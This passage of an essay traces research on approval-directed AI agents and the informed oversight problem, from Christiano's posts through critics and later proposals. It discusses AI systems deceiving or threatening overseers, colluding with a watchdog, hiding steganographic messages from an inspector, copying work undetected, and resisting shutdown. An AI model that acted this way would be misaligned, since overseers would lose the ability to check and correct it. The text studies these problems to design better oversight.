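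These versions cannot be more capable than the underlying program, and Christiano did not know whether they would match it. His intuition was that max-HCH probably would and the prediction version probably wouldn't. He also saw a tension between capability and safety, because a person who is cautious about accepting advice gets less from her helpers but is more likely to end up with a system that reflects her interests.

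### A proposer, a challenger and an operator

Christiano had already turned the idea into a procedure in the 2015 post *Concrete approval-directed agents*. The procedure uses two learning programs, A and B, and a human operator as the overseer. Christiano stressed that people could code it immediately, which he considered unusual among proposals meant to keep working as AI systems became more capable.

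1. The system asks A for an action. With a probability of 99%, it takes the action and moves on to the next decision.
2. With a probability of 1%, it first asks B for a 0 or a 1. If B gives 0, the system takes the action and B scores 0.
3. If B gives 1, it has challenged the action. The system calls the operator and asks her to score A's proposal and B's challenge.
4. The operator may start any number of further approval-directed agents to help her. They follow the same steps, except that their chance of skipping B is 0%, so B can challenge everything they do.
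5. She gives A +1 or −1 depending on whether the proposal seems good, and B +1 or −1 depending on whether the challenge was appropriate.
6. The system does not take the challenged action. It goes back to step 1 and asks A for another.

Out of a million actions, B examines about 10,000. If B challenges one in twenty of those, the operator has to look at 500. A learns only from the actions she scores, but developers train it to choose whatever would score highest if she scored it, so it should choose the other 999,500 as though she would look at those too.

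The scores also tell B when to speak up. If B thinks there is a probability *q* that the operator will find a challenge appropriate, then

expected score for challenging = *q* − (1 − *q*) = 2*q* − 1

Staying silent scores 0, so B should challenge whenever *q* is above one half.

The operator's helpers can add many reviews to the procedure. Suppose she consults ten agents during each review, each agent gives one answer, and B challenges one answer in twenty. Each challenge to a helper's answer requires another review. Including challenges to replacement answers, each review leads on average to about half a further review, so the operator does about two in total. If B challenges more than one answer in eleven, each review leads on average to more than one other, and the chain may never end. The procedure is practical only if most of the helpers' answers are already good enough to go unchallenged.

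Christiano nevertheless called it critical that the operator use other agents to find and weigh possible faults in A's proposal. B's challenge is a single digit with no explanation. If A proposes a contract with a harmful clause on page 90, the operator learns only that B expects her to object. She can ask one agent to look for the clause, another to argue that it is harmless, and others to check specific claims those two make. Without these agents, she has to judge the proposal by her own reading, and A was trained to produce proposals she likes. Christiano also suggested that she consult agents before starting, for instance to find software faults that A could use to interfere with the scoring.

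An earlier version included what he called a watchdog, a program slightly less intelligent than A and B that filtered their output before the operator saw it. He dropped it after deciding that A and B might implicitly communicate with the watchdog, in which case its limited intelligence would guarantee nothing. He wrote that this might be "a bad omen of surprises to come".

### What the operator has to understand

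In 2014 Hugh had to foresee which action would have better consequences, and Christiano treated knowing Arthur's reasons as a useful extra. The operator's instruction in 2015 is still only to score whether the proposal "seems like a good proposal". But Christiano's account of why the procedure might work asks for explanations. He rested it on three hopes:

- Explicability: an AI system that can choose a good action can give its reasons almost equally well. The explanation may take longer than the choice, but it has to be rigorous enough to separate correct actions from incorrect ones.
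- Efficacy: with help from other agents, the operator can evaluate a proposal as if she were as smart as they are. In particular, she can judge the reasons given for an action and determine whether it really does what she wants.
- Soundness: A cannot learn to produce actions that are bad but proof against criticism, such as one that damages the operator's judgment when she looks at it.

Christiano listed "the requirement for human understanding" among the features most likely to harm the system's performance. The requirement applies to the scheme as a whole. He did not tell the operator to reject every action she could not understand, but he hoped she would be able to judge the reasons for an action.

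The explanations matter only where results are a poor guide. If the operator can let a system do the task and then score the result, the hopes about explanation become trivial. Christiano had in mind tasks where a person may not be able to tell whether the system succeeded, where the outcome takes a very long time to arrive, or where letting the system try the task would give it a chance to interfere with the evaluation.

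Even simple skills can be hard to explain. Christiano gave the example of flying a drone. Developers can train a program to do this by rewarding good flights, but it is much harder to build a program that can tell a human operator why a particular adjustment of the motors suits a particular moment. He called training for such explanations "a tall order" and expected a first implementation to fall short of the best existing methods in most domains. But he set a much higher standard for success. An approval-directed agent should be able to do any task that developers could automate, with not much more resources and in a way the operator is happy with. For example, if an AI system could design a rocket to help it make paperclips, developers should be able to get the same rocket from an approval-directed agent, without the side effects.

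### What the induction assumes

Bootstrapping resembles a proof by induction. Hugh can judge a weak Arthur unaided. If Hugh and the current Arthur can always judge a slightly better Arthur, then repeating this step lets them judge an Arthur of any ability. Christiano never offered this as a proof, and some of the assumptions behind the repeated step are better supported than others.

He gave reasons to expect a small gap at each step. The assistant and the agent under review come from the same learner, so they improve together. By the time the operator meets a given version of A, people have already dealt with many systems only slightly less powerful, and she can consult other systems that are about as powerful as A. The argument works best if ability grows gradually. After a sudden jump, her assistants would be more capable too, but nobody would have judged how they behave at the new level.

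Christiano mostly hoped that each overseer would recognise a real improvement. In the 2014 post he wrote that the process should reach the desired limit, and that this "requires only" that simple overseers approve of moving to more powerful ones and can recognise appropriate improvements. He expected them to recognise improvements because they can think for a long time. By 2015 he was more careful, and pointed out that a person with an AI system is trivially as smart as the system, since she can do what it tells her. The operator still needs to evaluate its explanations without any outside source of correct answers. In 2016 he took up informed oversight, the further problem that even an overseer smarter than the agent may not know what the agent knows.

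The least secure assumption was that errors would not build up. If Hugh approves an Arthur with a subtle flaw, that Arthur helps him judge the next one and may lead him to approve a worse flaw. Christiano replied in 2014 that an approval-directed agent will look for flaws in its own design if its overseer wants it to, which helps as long as the overseer would recognise the flaw when the agent pointed it out.

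Large groups of helpers have a similar problem. Ought observes that the more people a method calls on, the more likely it is that one of them gets something wrong, so reliability has to grow along with ability. If each of the 11,111 people in the earlier example has a one in 10,000 chance of making a mistake, the chance that none of them does is about one in three. Some mistakes will be harmless, and Hugh can put the same question to three helpers and take the majority answer. If each is wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But three perfect copies of Hugh given the same question will make the same mistake, so he would have to approach it in different ways.

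Christiano relied on practice to deal with deliberate attempts to get round the operator. People can run the evaluation, see which attacks succeed and correct them. This works for what he called recoverable problems, such as an attempt by A to deceive the operator, which B or another agent can rebut. It does not work if A threatens the operator or takes over the computer that records her scores before she has consulted anyone, and he noted that for some problems even a few failures are too many. He was unsure how well the scheme would work once the AI systems were much more intelligent than their users. As far as he knew in 2015, nobody had studied bootstrapping.

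## 2015: act-based agents and whether they are goal-directed after all

By 2015 Christiano had described two other kinds of learning system alongside the approval-directed agent, and he thought all three were safer than goal-directed machines for the same reason. In Arbital's *Act based agents* he gave them a shared name, which Yudkowsky had suggested. An act-based agent does what its user wants done now, instead of steering towards the future its user wants. The name covers:

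- approval-directed agents, which choose whatever the user would rate highest
- imitation learners, which do as the user would instruct them
- narrow value learners, which take the action the user would prefer, judging by the smaller aims the user is pursuing, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone

The queen sacrifice shows how much each agent requires of Hugh. An approval-directed agent plays it if Hugh would see, after long thought, that the move is good. An imitation learner plays it only if Hugh would have found it himself, which is harder than recognising it. A narrow value learner needs Hugh to have aims it can infer, and it looks for ways to serve them, even if he would neither find the move nor recognise it as good. But it won't replace those aims with very different ones, so if Hugh is trying to protect his queen, it will help him do that.

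Christiano thought all three had the same drawback. They have only as much foresight as their user, so the user has to be roughly the AI's intellectual peer. He suggested that this is less demanding than it sounds, because a person may take days to evaluate a decision the AI made in seconds, can use other act-based agents, and can leave the job to people she trusts, as she already does with the engineers at Google. He intended the arrangement to last only until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable.

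The post comes closer than the 2014 one to requiring that people understand what the agents do. Christiano wrote that the whole process stays comprehensible, and that "if humans can't understand how an action helps them achieve their goals", the agent doesn't take it. He was describing how things would go, and did not tell overseers to reject whatever they can't follow. The 2014 rule doesn't imply that agents would avoid such actions either. Hugh might rate a baffling proposal highly because the last hundred baffling proposals worked, and in 2014 Christiano had welcomed decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand.

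### Short-term preferences on reflection

Christiano wrote that these agents serve their users' short-term preferences, a phrase that confused people for years. In the discussion under Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Wei Dai, a persistent critic of his proposals, complained that its meaning changed depending on what Christiano was arguing. According to Dai, Christiano seemed to mean modest wishes about the task at hand when he argued that the agents were safe, but something as broad as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" when he argued that they could compete with unsafe AI.

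Christiano answered that he meant short-term preferences on reflection, which are what a person would want to happen next if she had plenty of time to think about it. For example, AlphaZero's long-term preference is to win the game, its short-term preference is the move its neural network suggests without any search, and its short-term preference on reflection is the move it chooses after searching through many continuations. That search takes into account how the game might end, but the result is still a preference about the next move.

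Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, worried that an agent serving short-term preferences would feed people sweets, since they like the taste and abstain only for their future health. Christiano replied that short-term preferences concern the near future, but that people rank near futures partly by what they lead to. Someone who cares about having teeth in ten years has a short-term preference for not eating a bag of toffees tonight.

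This answers the objection about sweets but makes the preference harder to observe, because it depends on reflection the user hasn't done. Dai pointed out that an AI might conclude that its user would, on reflection, want it to keep running, and then resist when she tried to turn it off. Such an AI would not be corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or shut it down. Christiano accepted that an act-based agent is corrigible only if its user would, on reflection, want it to be, and said that developers might want to enforce corrigibility in every case. Dai added that an agent could learn its user's present wishes perfectly and still be wrong about how she would reflect.

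Christiano also admitted that in 2015 he had used "narrow" for what he now called "short-term", and Dai recorded the distinction in a *List of resolved confusions about IDA*. The 2015 post does not contain the words "on reflection", but Christiano said in 2019 that it was correct if readers understood "preferences" to mean "preferences on reflection".

### Rating an action or scoring a whole future

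Christiano expected act-based agents to work acceptably even if they understood their users poorly. Even a vague model of a person is enough to predict that she would not approve of being killed, would not order it and does not want it. An agent with a roughly right model would ask her what to do and avoid manipulating her, which would eventually lead to what she wants. He pictured a "massive crater" of good-enough behaviors around the right one, so developers would only need to land somewhere inside it.

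A comment on Arbital applies the idea to the instruction "paint all the cars pink". A machine that adopted this as its goal would have reason to paint every car it could reach. An act-based agent treats the instruction as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. She would consider her neighbours' feelings about their own cars as well as getting the cars painted.

In *Abstract approval-direction*, also on Arbital, Christiano compared a goal-directed agent with an approval-directed one. The goal-directed agent maximises a utility function *U*, which scores whole futures and so needs the far-sighted judge he had called overkill in 2014. The approval-directed agent maximises *V*(*a*), the extent to which its human operator would consider action *a* good "upon reflection". Christiano wrote that to judge an action, "I need to know everything that AI system knows — and nothing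 more."

He illustrated this with two boxes, A and B, one of which contains a diamond. Suppose the AI has noticed a scratch on box A that makes it 70% likely to hold the diamond. If the operator sees the scratch too and thinks at least as long as the AI did, she will also favour A, even if she never finds out where the diamond is. An agent that predicts her opinion then does as well as one that predicts where the diamond is. But if she hasn't seen the scratch and has some weak reason to prefer B, that agent will choose B.

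In 2014, Hugh, the overseer, had to foresee which action would have better consequences. In 2015, Christiano specified how much knowledge that foresight takes. He also asked whether a person could get it, because training on real ratings limits her reflection to something like a week of work with existing AI systems. He thought it was a big open question whether that would leave her well enough informed.

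Christiano claimed that approval-direction also makes agents corrigible with almost no extra work. An AI considering whether to take its user's brain apart to learn everything it holds about her values can easily predict that she won't approve. If she has firmly told the AI to turn off, it does so even if it believes it could serve her better by running, unless she would make an exception given what it actually knows. Christiano acknowledged that this does little to explain how a machine should doubt its own reasoning, and just passes the problem to the overseer.

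Another advantage was that developers could build the agent without first settling certain philosophical questions, such as which decision theory (a general account of how to make rational choices) to use. If following a theory would mean doing something repugnant, the operator would rate that action badly.

In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) worked out when the overseer really has this control. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take a closed box alone or also take an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory says to take one box, since people who do so usually find the million. Causal decision theory says to take both, because the choice can't change what is already there. Oesterheld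 proved that the overseer's theory determines what the agent does if the overseer rates the agent on its choice alone, while the agent's own theory does if the overseer sees the winnings first. An overseer who wants to decide such questions herself should therefore rate the agent before she sees any results, although the rating will be less accurate and the agent may learn more slowly.

### The agent is still maximising something

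Christiano admitted in 2015 that he couldn't say exactly what separates an act-based agent from a traditional rational one. A chess player may have preferences about the next move, about keeping a bishop, about winning, about the respect that winning brings and about living a fulfilling life. It isn't clear where in this series a preference becomes the kind of goal Bostrom warned about.

Issa Rice collected the resulting doubts in *Possibility of act-based agents*. An approval-directed agent picks the action with the highest expected rating, so it is still maximising a score. If a misleading action would score higher than an honest one, the agent has the same reason to choose it as a goal-directed agent has to seize resources.

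In a comment on Arbital, Christiano reported a similar objection from Yudkowsky. A system that learns to predict people might conclude that they approve of whatever maximises expected utility, then fill in the wrong utility function. It could kill its users because that was the best action according to its mistaken account of their values. Christiano wrote that, to a human, the prediction that people would endorse this is "comically bad", and he thought an AI could learn that fairly easily.

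Ryan Carey, replying on the same page, agreed that actions close to good ones may be good too if the agent acts roughly as people do, but thought the argument failed for an agent that searches for the best-scoring action. Suppose that, among the actions a person might plausibly take, one in a million is a disaster that the agent's model of Hugh wrongly scores at 1. An agent that imitates people takes it one time in a million. An agent that checks every action and picks the one with the top score takes it whenever nothing else scores as high. A compromise called quantilising has the agent choose at random from, say, the best-scoring 1% of the actions a person might take. This makes any one action at most 100 times likelier, so the risk is at most one in 10,000.

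Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky works best for plainly terrible actions, because only a very poor model would predict that Hugh approves of them. It doesn't help with an action that would fool Hugh himself, because the model would then be right to predict his approval.

For those cases, Christiano relied partly on internal approval-direction, his 2014 idea that the overseer's approval should also govern each step of the agent's thinking. *Abstract approval-direction* describes two ways to choose an internal step *i*. The agent can pick whichever step leads to a final action with the highest *V*(*a*), or each step can have its own rating *V*ᵢ. He preferred the second where possible. The first is a form of goal-directed planning, but he didn't think it was dangerous, because the planning only serves to choose one action. To be dangerous, a mistake would have to cause irreversible trouble before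 the agent had finished deciding.

The only counterexample he offered, which he didn't take very seriously, was extortion of a component inside the AI. Somebody might run many copies of the AI's memory-management unit and reward them for forgetting a critical fact, so that the real unit, unable to tell whether it was one of the copies, would forget it too. His argument is more reassuring for an agent that makes many small decisions than for one that thinks for a month before acting.

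Rice's notes list further replies. The overseer is supposed to be much smarter than the agent in training, which makes tricks easier to catch. The agent also searches over single actions, so it can't brainwash Hugh in ten steps unless he would approve of each step. Rice observed that this depends on what counts as one action. A chess move is too small to hide much, but Christiano sometimes wrote as if "help me stay in control" were a single action, and a request that broad could cover a long series of steps.

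The notes describe a second doubt, about what might develop inside the agent. The best way to predict an overseer may be to run a component that has goals and makes plans, and that component might eventually overpower the approval-directed layer around it. Christiano responded with a research programme, including ways to train systems against their worst mistakes and to keep the overseer informed, so the doubt remained open.

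### Letting the present overseer judge the plan

Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, gave a clearer account of what approval-direction might achieve even if the agent maximises. He discussed wireheading, where an agent obtains the signal of success without succeeding. An agent that tries to maximise the reward it receives has reason to take control of the reward's source. Demski called this the easy problem because it has a known fix, which is for the agent to score each plan with its current utility function. A plan to rewrite that function so that everything gets the highest score then scores badly, because it achieves nothing good by the current function.

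The fix doesn't help much if the function refers to a person. If the agent's aim is that Hugh should like the results, it can leave the function alone and work on Hugh. This is the hard problem of wireheading, and approval-direction applies the same fix to it. For a plan *p*, let

later(*p*) = how highly Hugh would rate *p* after the agent had carried it out

now(*p*) = how highly Hugh, as he is today, would rate *p* if he considered it

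Useful, honest work might score 0.8 on both now(*p*), Hugh's present rating of a plan, and later(*p*), the rating he would give it afterwards. A plan to brainwash Hugh scores 0 on now(*p*) but 1 on later(*p*), because by then he will love it. An agent that maximises the later rating brainwashes him, while one that maximises the present rating does the useful work but is still a maximiser. Arthur was already doing something like maximising the present rating in 2014, when it compared the ratings Hugh would give two actions in the same state of mind.

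Hindsight is harder to fit into this account. In 2014 Christiano had suggested that Hugh could judge after learning how things turned out, but by then the plan could have affected Hugh himself. Liang and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating the purchase without letting the assistant's words affect the simulation.

The present Hugh also has to notice what is wrong with a plan. He will reject one labelled "brainwash Hugh", but he may accept a report with a misleading chart on page 40. Demski found a similar need for understanding when he extended the idea to goals in the physical world. Suppose developers teach a system to build bridges by showing it examples. If it recognises a bridge by what its camera shows, it can succeed by playing itself a video. If it instead learns to recognise bridges in its model of the world, the concept "whatever people labelled as a bridge in these examples"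 will always fit the examples at least as well as "a bridge". More examples can't rule that concept out, because the developers would have to label the same case as both a bridge and not a bridge.

Demski suggested letting people judge the system's hypotheses directly, for instance by asking them about bridges in imaginary worlds where nobody is around to label anything. The system would then have to explain its model of the world in terms people understand, which Demski called "its own pandora's box".

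### Approval as pride

Demski left open two questions about approval-directed agents: whether anyone can trust the agent's learned model of human judgment, and how such an agent could compete with systems that plan ahead. Byrnes took up both in March 2026. He thought iterated amplification would never produce anything powerful enough to matter much, but he wanted to keep the idea of approval-directed agents without it.

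For Byrnes, both problems concern the learned stand-in that does nearly all of the overseer's judging. Its judgments may differ from hers, and she can't easily check them because the agent forms its plans in terms of a world model that people can't read. The stand-in is also limited to what she knows, so it can't rate the plan about plasma resonances. Byrnes thought this limit is more severe when the overseer is part of the agent's thinking, because an overseer outside the agent can at least wait to see whether the device works.

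Byrnes bases his case for the idea on the example of Alex, who is reluctant to trick Hugh because he takes pride in being honest. In Demski's terms, the Hugh whom Alex imagines gives the present rating. Byrnes attributes this pride to what he calls Approval Reward, a hypothesised inborn part of the brain's reward system that makes it pleasant to see oneself as someone an admired person would approve of. He notes that people sometimes act on such pride even when they are sure nobody will ever find out, or when the people they care about most will despise them for it. Alex might still deceive Hugh if other motives outweighed his pride, and the example doesn't show how often they would.

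Some commenters on the post doubted that pride solves either problem. One asked what would correct an imagined overseer whose approval had drifted away from what is good, since an imagined person never gets feedback. Another wondered whether copies of an AI might come to take pride in one another's approval, so that the whole group's values drifted together.

A commenter also raised a doubt about the limit on competence, suggesting that the cleverest people may choose mathematics over philosophy and long-term strategy because others can check their work only in the first. If people face the same limit, their example isn't evidence that it can be overcome. The commenter also suspected that some people do good partly because their intelligence is limited, and pointed out that if developers limited an AI's intelligence for that reason, somebody would copy the design and remove the limit.

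Byrnes replied that his point was narrower. A string theorist can try to live in a way that Jesus or a cartoon character would approve of, though neither could assess string theory. The physicist considers what that figure would approve of when deciding how to behave, but uses their own knowledge to do physics. If an agent worked this way, its overseer would not have to understand every technical idea. But this would not help her judge whether an experiment she can't follow is dangerous, and an honest agent could be wrong about that too.

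One commenter proposed rewarding the AI for explanations that the simulated overseer understands well enough to repeat the experiments. The commenter argued that the AI didn't start with the concept of a plasma resonance, so either it built the concept from others that are "hopefully closer to being comprehensible", or the concept is nonsense and the overseer should reject the plan. This is close to Christiano's 2015 hope that a system able to choose a good action can also explain it, but the commenter gave no evidence that the simpler concepts would be simple enough for the overseer to understand.

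## 2016: why a smarter overseer may still misjudge an action

In Christiano's example of the two boxes, the operator prefers the wrong box because she hasn't seen a scratch that the AI has detected. In February 2016, in a post on what he called adequate oversight, he took up the general question of how much an overseer must know before an agent that only maximizes its rating will also do its best for her. He had mostly relied on the overseer being smarter than the agent, but a smarter overseer can still rate a bad action highly when only the agent has the information that shows it is bad.

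### When a better-informed overseer is enough

Christiano began with two perfect Bayesian reasoners. Such a reasoner draws every conclusion that follows from what it has observed, and believes each one exactly as strongly as the evidence warrants. Suppose the overseer has observed everything the agent has observed, and more besides. Let *U*(*a*) be how good action *a* really is for her, and let *B*(*a*) be her estimate of it, which is also the agent's reward:

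*B*(*a*) = E[*U*(*a*) | everything the overseer has observed]

The agent doesn't know what else she has observed, so it can't work out *B*(*a*) exactly. It can only average over the possibilities, giving each the weight that its own evidence supports. That average equals the agent's own estimate of the action's value:

E[*B*(*a*) | everything the agent has observed] = E[*U*(*a*) | everything the agent has observed]

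The agent can expect a better-informed overseer to disagree with it, but it can't predict whether she will rate the action higher or lower than it does. If it could, it would already have changed its estimate. Statisticians call this the law of iterated expectations.

Suppose the agent is advising its overseer on which of two houses to buy. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the brick house has a sound roof. The brick house is worth 10 to her if the roof is sound and nothing otherwise, while the wooden house is worth 6 for certain. She has read a surveyor's report that the agent hasn't seen, so she will rate the brick house at either 10 or 0. The agent expects a rating of 7 and recommends the brick house, as it would have if it had cared only about finding her a good home.

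So an agent that maximises her estimate is making a good-faith effort to do well. It may be wrong about the roof, but it can't expect a better score by recommending a house it believes to be worse. *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016) states the more general condition that the reward has to be an efficient estimate of the true value relative to the agent, meaning the agent can't predict in which direction the estimate is wrong.

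A third house, by the river, looks like a 9 on paper, but the agent has found an old newspaper report of a flood and knows that the house is worth 1. The overseer hasn't read the report, so she will rate the house at 9, and the agent recommends it. She may know far more than the agent about roofs, builders and prices, but the derivation fails because the agent knows one thing about this house that she doesn't.

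Giving her every document the agent has read would solve the problem in this example if she were a perfect reasoner. But she could have the same thousand pages about the house as the agent and still miss the flood, because noticing it requires comparing a map on page 12 with an insurance claim on page 840. Real overseers and agents find only some of the arguments their evidence contains. An agent considers many possible actions and often chooses one because of an argument it has found. If she hasn't found that argument, she is less informed than the agent about that action, even if she is better informed about everything else.

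Training can produce the same result even if the agent does not intend it. Suppose an agent produces ten million outputs during training, one in a thousand has a serious hidden flaw, and the overseer catches 99% of these. She catches 9,900 flawed outputs and rates the other 100 highly. Training then discourages the kinds of flaw she caught and reinforces the kinds she missed.

She also can't easily find out what she is missing. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) models an observer by the things it can't tell apart, and proves that an observer can't discover this blind spot by looking at those things one at a time. If two essays look equally original to her, reading each one won't show her that one is a copy. She can learn about the blind spot only from somebody who can tell them apart, and in this setting that is often the agent.

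### Copying from a library

Christiano called this difficulty the informed oversight problem and stated it as a game. The agent receives an input *x* and produces an output *y*. The overseer looks at both and gives a reward *B*(*x*, *y*), and the developers train the agent to maximise it. The output's true value to the overseer is *U*(*x*, *y*). The task is to change the game so that the agent maximises *U* to the best of its ability. A dull essay is acceptable if the agent can't tell dull from interesting, but the agent should not write a worse essay than it could in order to get a higher reward.

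His example was plagiarism. The agent is given a topic and has to write an original critical essay on it, using a library for research. The overseer is a much better critic than the agent. The agent finds a good essay in one of the books, changes some of the wording and hands it in. The agent knows which book it copied from, while the overseer can read any book in the library but not all of them. If there are a million books and she has time to open a hundred, her chance of opening the right one is one in 10,000.

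Years later, Wei Dai and Christiano debated a rule under which the overseer refuses everything she doesn't understand. That rule would not help her here, because she understands the essay but doesn't know where it came from.

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues gave a similar example. A program trained to write novels could copy an existing one and apply a simple rewriting scheme. A text search would miss the copy, but a person comparing the two books would see it at once. They listed adequate supervision by a smarter agent as a key assumption behind approval-directed agents, but thought a smarter system probably can't reliably assess a simpler one in every case.

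Researchers have since studied a real case similar to the library thought experiment. Earlier work had asked experts to rate the novelty and feasibility of AI-generated research ideas, and had reported that AI systems could produce novel ones. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for existing work that resembled 50 AI-written research documents. The experts found that 12 of the documents (24%) paraphrased earlier work or borrowed significantly from it, all without acknowledging the source. Automated plagiarism detectors did badly in controlled tests on deliberately copied ideas. Informed people who search for copying can therefore find a good deal of it. But Gupta and Pruthi did not show that the models knew they were copying, and the informed oversight problem concerns things that the agent knows.

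Taylor and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with another case. One system draws pictures of cats, and a second has to make sure that the first isn't sending secret messages to a third by steganography, which means hiding a message inside something innocent. Each pixel in a digital picture is a set of numbers, and changing the last binary digit of each number makes no visible difference. A picture of a thousand by a thousand pixels, with three colours each, has three million such digits, enough for a short novel. If the first system encrypts the message so that only the third can read it, the digits look random, as they would in a picture with no message. The second system can be far more intelligent than the first and still be unable to tell whether a picture contains a message.

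They distinguished this from scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system when human feedback is expensive. A company could solve that problem by hiring more reviewers, but this would not help the inspector with the cats.

### One query against a thousand

Christiano also reduced the problem to a toy model in which the agent and the overseer can learn things only by consulting an oracle. The oracle is a black box that takes a binary string and returns another, with no pattern anyone could use to predict its answers. Effort is measured by the number of queries.

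The input *x* is a 10-bit string, and the agent has to find a string *y* for which the oracle returns *x*. The oracle's 1,024 possible answers are equally likely, so an honest agent that tries one string after another needs about 1,024 queries on average. There is also a shortcut that takes one query: if the agent sends the oracle *x* together with any 80-bit string *z*, the oracle returns a *y* that works. The overseer wants a *y* found by honest search and considers one from the shortcut worthless, as she would a copied essay.

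The overseer can simply send *y* to the oracle and check whether it returns *x*. This takes one query, but both kinds of *y* pass. The agent gets the same reward either way, and cheating saves it about 1,023 queries.

The agent made up *z*, so it already has the string, but the overseer needs *z* to prove that the agent cheated. Finding it by trial may mean searching through 2⁸⁰ strings, about 1.2 million billion billion, which would take 38 million years at a billion queries a second. Even if the overseer is a million times as capable as the honest agent, and so can make about a billion queries for each answer she checks, her chance of finding *z* is less than one in a million billion.

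The model leaves out nearly everything that would help a real overseer. The oracle's answers contain none of the traces that human plagiarists leave, such as a change of style or an anachronism. But the model does show that being smarter than the agent does not guarantee that the overseer will notice. Any solution has to give her information about how the agent arrived at its answer, or make the agent want to tell her.

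### Reading the agent's work

The most direct remedy is for the overseer to look at the agent's computation as well as its output. In the toy model, a list of the agent's queries shows whether it cheated, because a cheating agent makes only one query. In the library example, the overseer could limit her reading to the books the agent consulted.

Both cases assume that the agent keeps a record she can read, as it does when it looks things up in an external memory. But the agent might instead have read the whole library during training, so that its network can reproduce parts of a book without looking anything up. The information is then somewhere in millions of numbers that training adjusted for other purposes. Christiano wrote that developers would need new techniques to make it available to the overseer. Modern language models often write out their reasoning, but the text may omit some of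 what led to the answer. jessicat wanted a solution that assumed as little as possible about the agent's internal design.

Another remedy is to train a separate system to explain the agent's output, and to reward it when its explanation changes the overseer's mind. If the explainer sees only *y*, it has to search the same 2⁸⁰ strings as she does. If it can also see inside the agent, it has to be able to interpret what it sees, which she can't do herself but must train it to do. She can reward it for identifying chapter 3 of a particular book as the source, because she can open the book and check. If it finds no source, she can't tell whether the essay is original or the explainer missed the source.

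The same difference between good and bad news appears in jessicat's examples. Suppose the overseer wants part of any valid solution to a Sudoku puzzle, and the agent gives her a few numbers. The puzzle may have many solutions, so she can solve it herself and still not know whether those numbers fit one. The agent can prove that they do by showing her the rest of its grid. But an artist who has hidden nothing in a picture of a cat has nothing similar to show her as proof. According to a comment on Arbital's *Informed oversight*, there is a short proof that the picture is bad, if it is bad, but no short proof that it is good. Real decisions will have arguments on both sides, so the comment asked how to get the agent to produce the negative ones.

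One could instead require the artist to choose the last digits by a provably random method. This works for the cat pictures, but jessicat doubted that it would work for substantially different problems.

### Paying for explanations

Christiano suggested that the agent produce a report along with each action, and that the overseer reward it for both. In the library, the report could list the works that the essay draws on. Let *w* be the weight she gives to informative reports:

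reward = approval of the action + *w* × informativeness of the report

Suppose the overseer would give an honest essay by this agent an approval of 0.7, and a copied one 0.9 if she didn't know it was copied and 0 if she did. Suppose also that a report naming the copied source has an informativeness of 1, and that an honest essay has no such source to report.

| What the agent does | Approval | Informativeness | Reward |
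|---|---|---|---|
| Writes an honest essay | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Copies and conceals the source | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Copies and reports the source | 0 | 1 | *w* |

The agent copies and keeps quiet if *w* is below 0.9, and copies and confesses if *w* is above 0.9, because a confession is then worth more than a good essay. No weight makes it write the honest essay. With too little weight on explanation the agent hides facts, and with too much it looks for actions that leave it a lot to explain. The commenter on Arbital had the second result in mind when warning that such agents would choose actions because they are rich in information.

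Taylor and colleagues also raised the difficulty of deciding what the report should contain. A list of sources would expose plagiarism but not a hidden message. If the system might commit a third offence that nobody has thought of, the overseer doesn't know what kind of report to ask for.

*Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, a May 2017 proposal by William Saunders, tried to remove the conflict by letting the overseer remember earlier reports. She uses them to rate the action before she reads the new report, and she rewards only information that is new to her. The first time the agent copies an essay and admits it, it earns 0.9 for the essay and *w* for the report. If it tries the same trick again, she recognises it and gives 0 for both, so an honest essay earns more. The agent also gains nothing by hiding the trick to reuse it later, because developers train it on each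 essay separately.

For this to work, the agent has to tell her its general technique, such as "I take essays from out-of-print books and change the names", so that she knows what to look for. If it reports only that this essay came from page 40 of a certain book, it can copy from another book tomorrow. Saunders noted that such explanations may be hard to train, since the agent earns the full reward for each kind only once. An agent may also learn a deception before it learns to explain it, and until it does, the overseer can't tell that anything is wrong. The method doesn't help with deceptions that nobody can explain in general terms.

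### Punishing rarely but heavily

Saunders had another idea that does not depend on the agent's cooperation. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* applies Jeremy Bentham's argument about punishment to AI systems: the less certain a punishment is, the more severe it has to be. The overseer needs a test that catches a forbidden action with some probability *p* above zero, which can be tiny, and she sets the punishment for any action she catches in inverse proportion to *p*.

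In the library, she opens a hundred books at random, so *p* is one in 10,000. Let the punishment be 2/*p*, or 20,000. An agent that copies expects

0.9 × (1 − *p*) − *p* × (2/*p*) ≈ 0.9 − 2 = −1.1

That is worse than the 0.7 for an honest essay or the 0 for doing nothing. The *p* cancels out, so the method appears to work for any probability. In the toy model, the overseer would guess a *z* at random and, in the one case in 2⁸⁰ where she guessed right, impose a punishment of about 2.4 × 10²⁴.

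An agent that isn't sure whether it is breaking a rule may avoid a more valuable action. Saunders's agent can write about Shakespeare or about an obscure blog post. It can't have read every book on Shakespeare, so its essay might happen to resemble several of them, and each such book adds to the punishment it expects. It will therefore choose the blog post, even if an essay on Shakespeare would be much more valuable. The agent also comes to prefer actions that would be hard to detect if they were forbidden, which makes the overseer's work harder. Saunders worked out a version that avoids most of this if the overseer knows how likely she was to catch the agent, but acknowledged that in practice she usually wouldn't know.

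A commenter on *Improbable Oversight* pointed out that if an original essay is likely to resemble some rare book by accident, the agent might do best to commit the most obvious plagiarism possible, because plagiarism that is easy to catch gets the smallest punishment. Saunders replied that doing nothing would still score higher than obvious plagiarism, so the method would at least fail safely.

The most damaging reply was that an agent learns only from the rewards it actually receives in training. If the overseer's test succeeds less than once in a billion tries, the agent will never be punished in training, and developers will get the same agent they would have got without the test.

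The commenter also gave a formula for how many examples the agent needs. To estimate the average reward for an action to within an error of *ε*, it needs about

variance of the reward ÷ *ε*²

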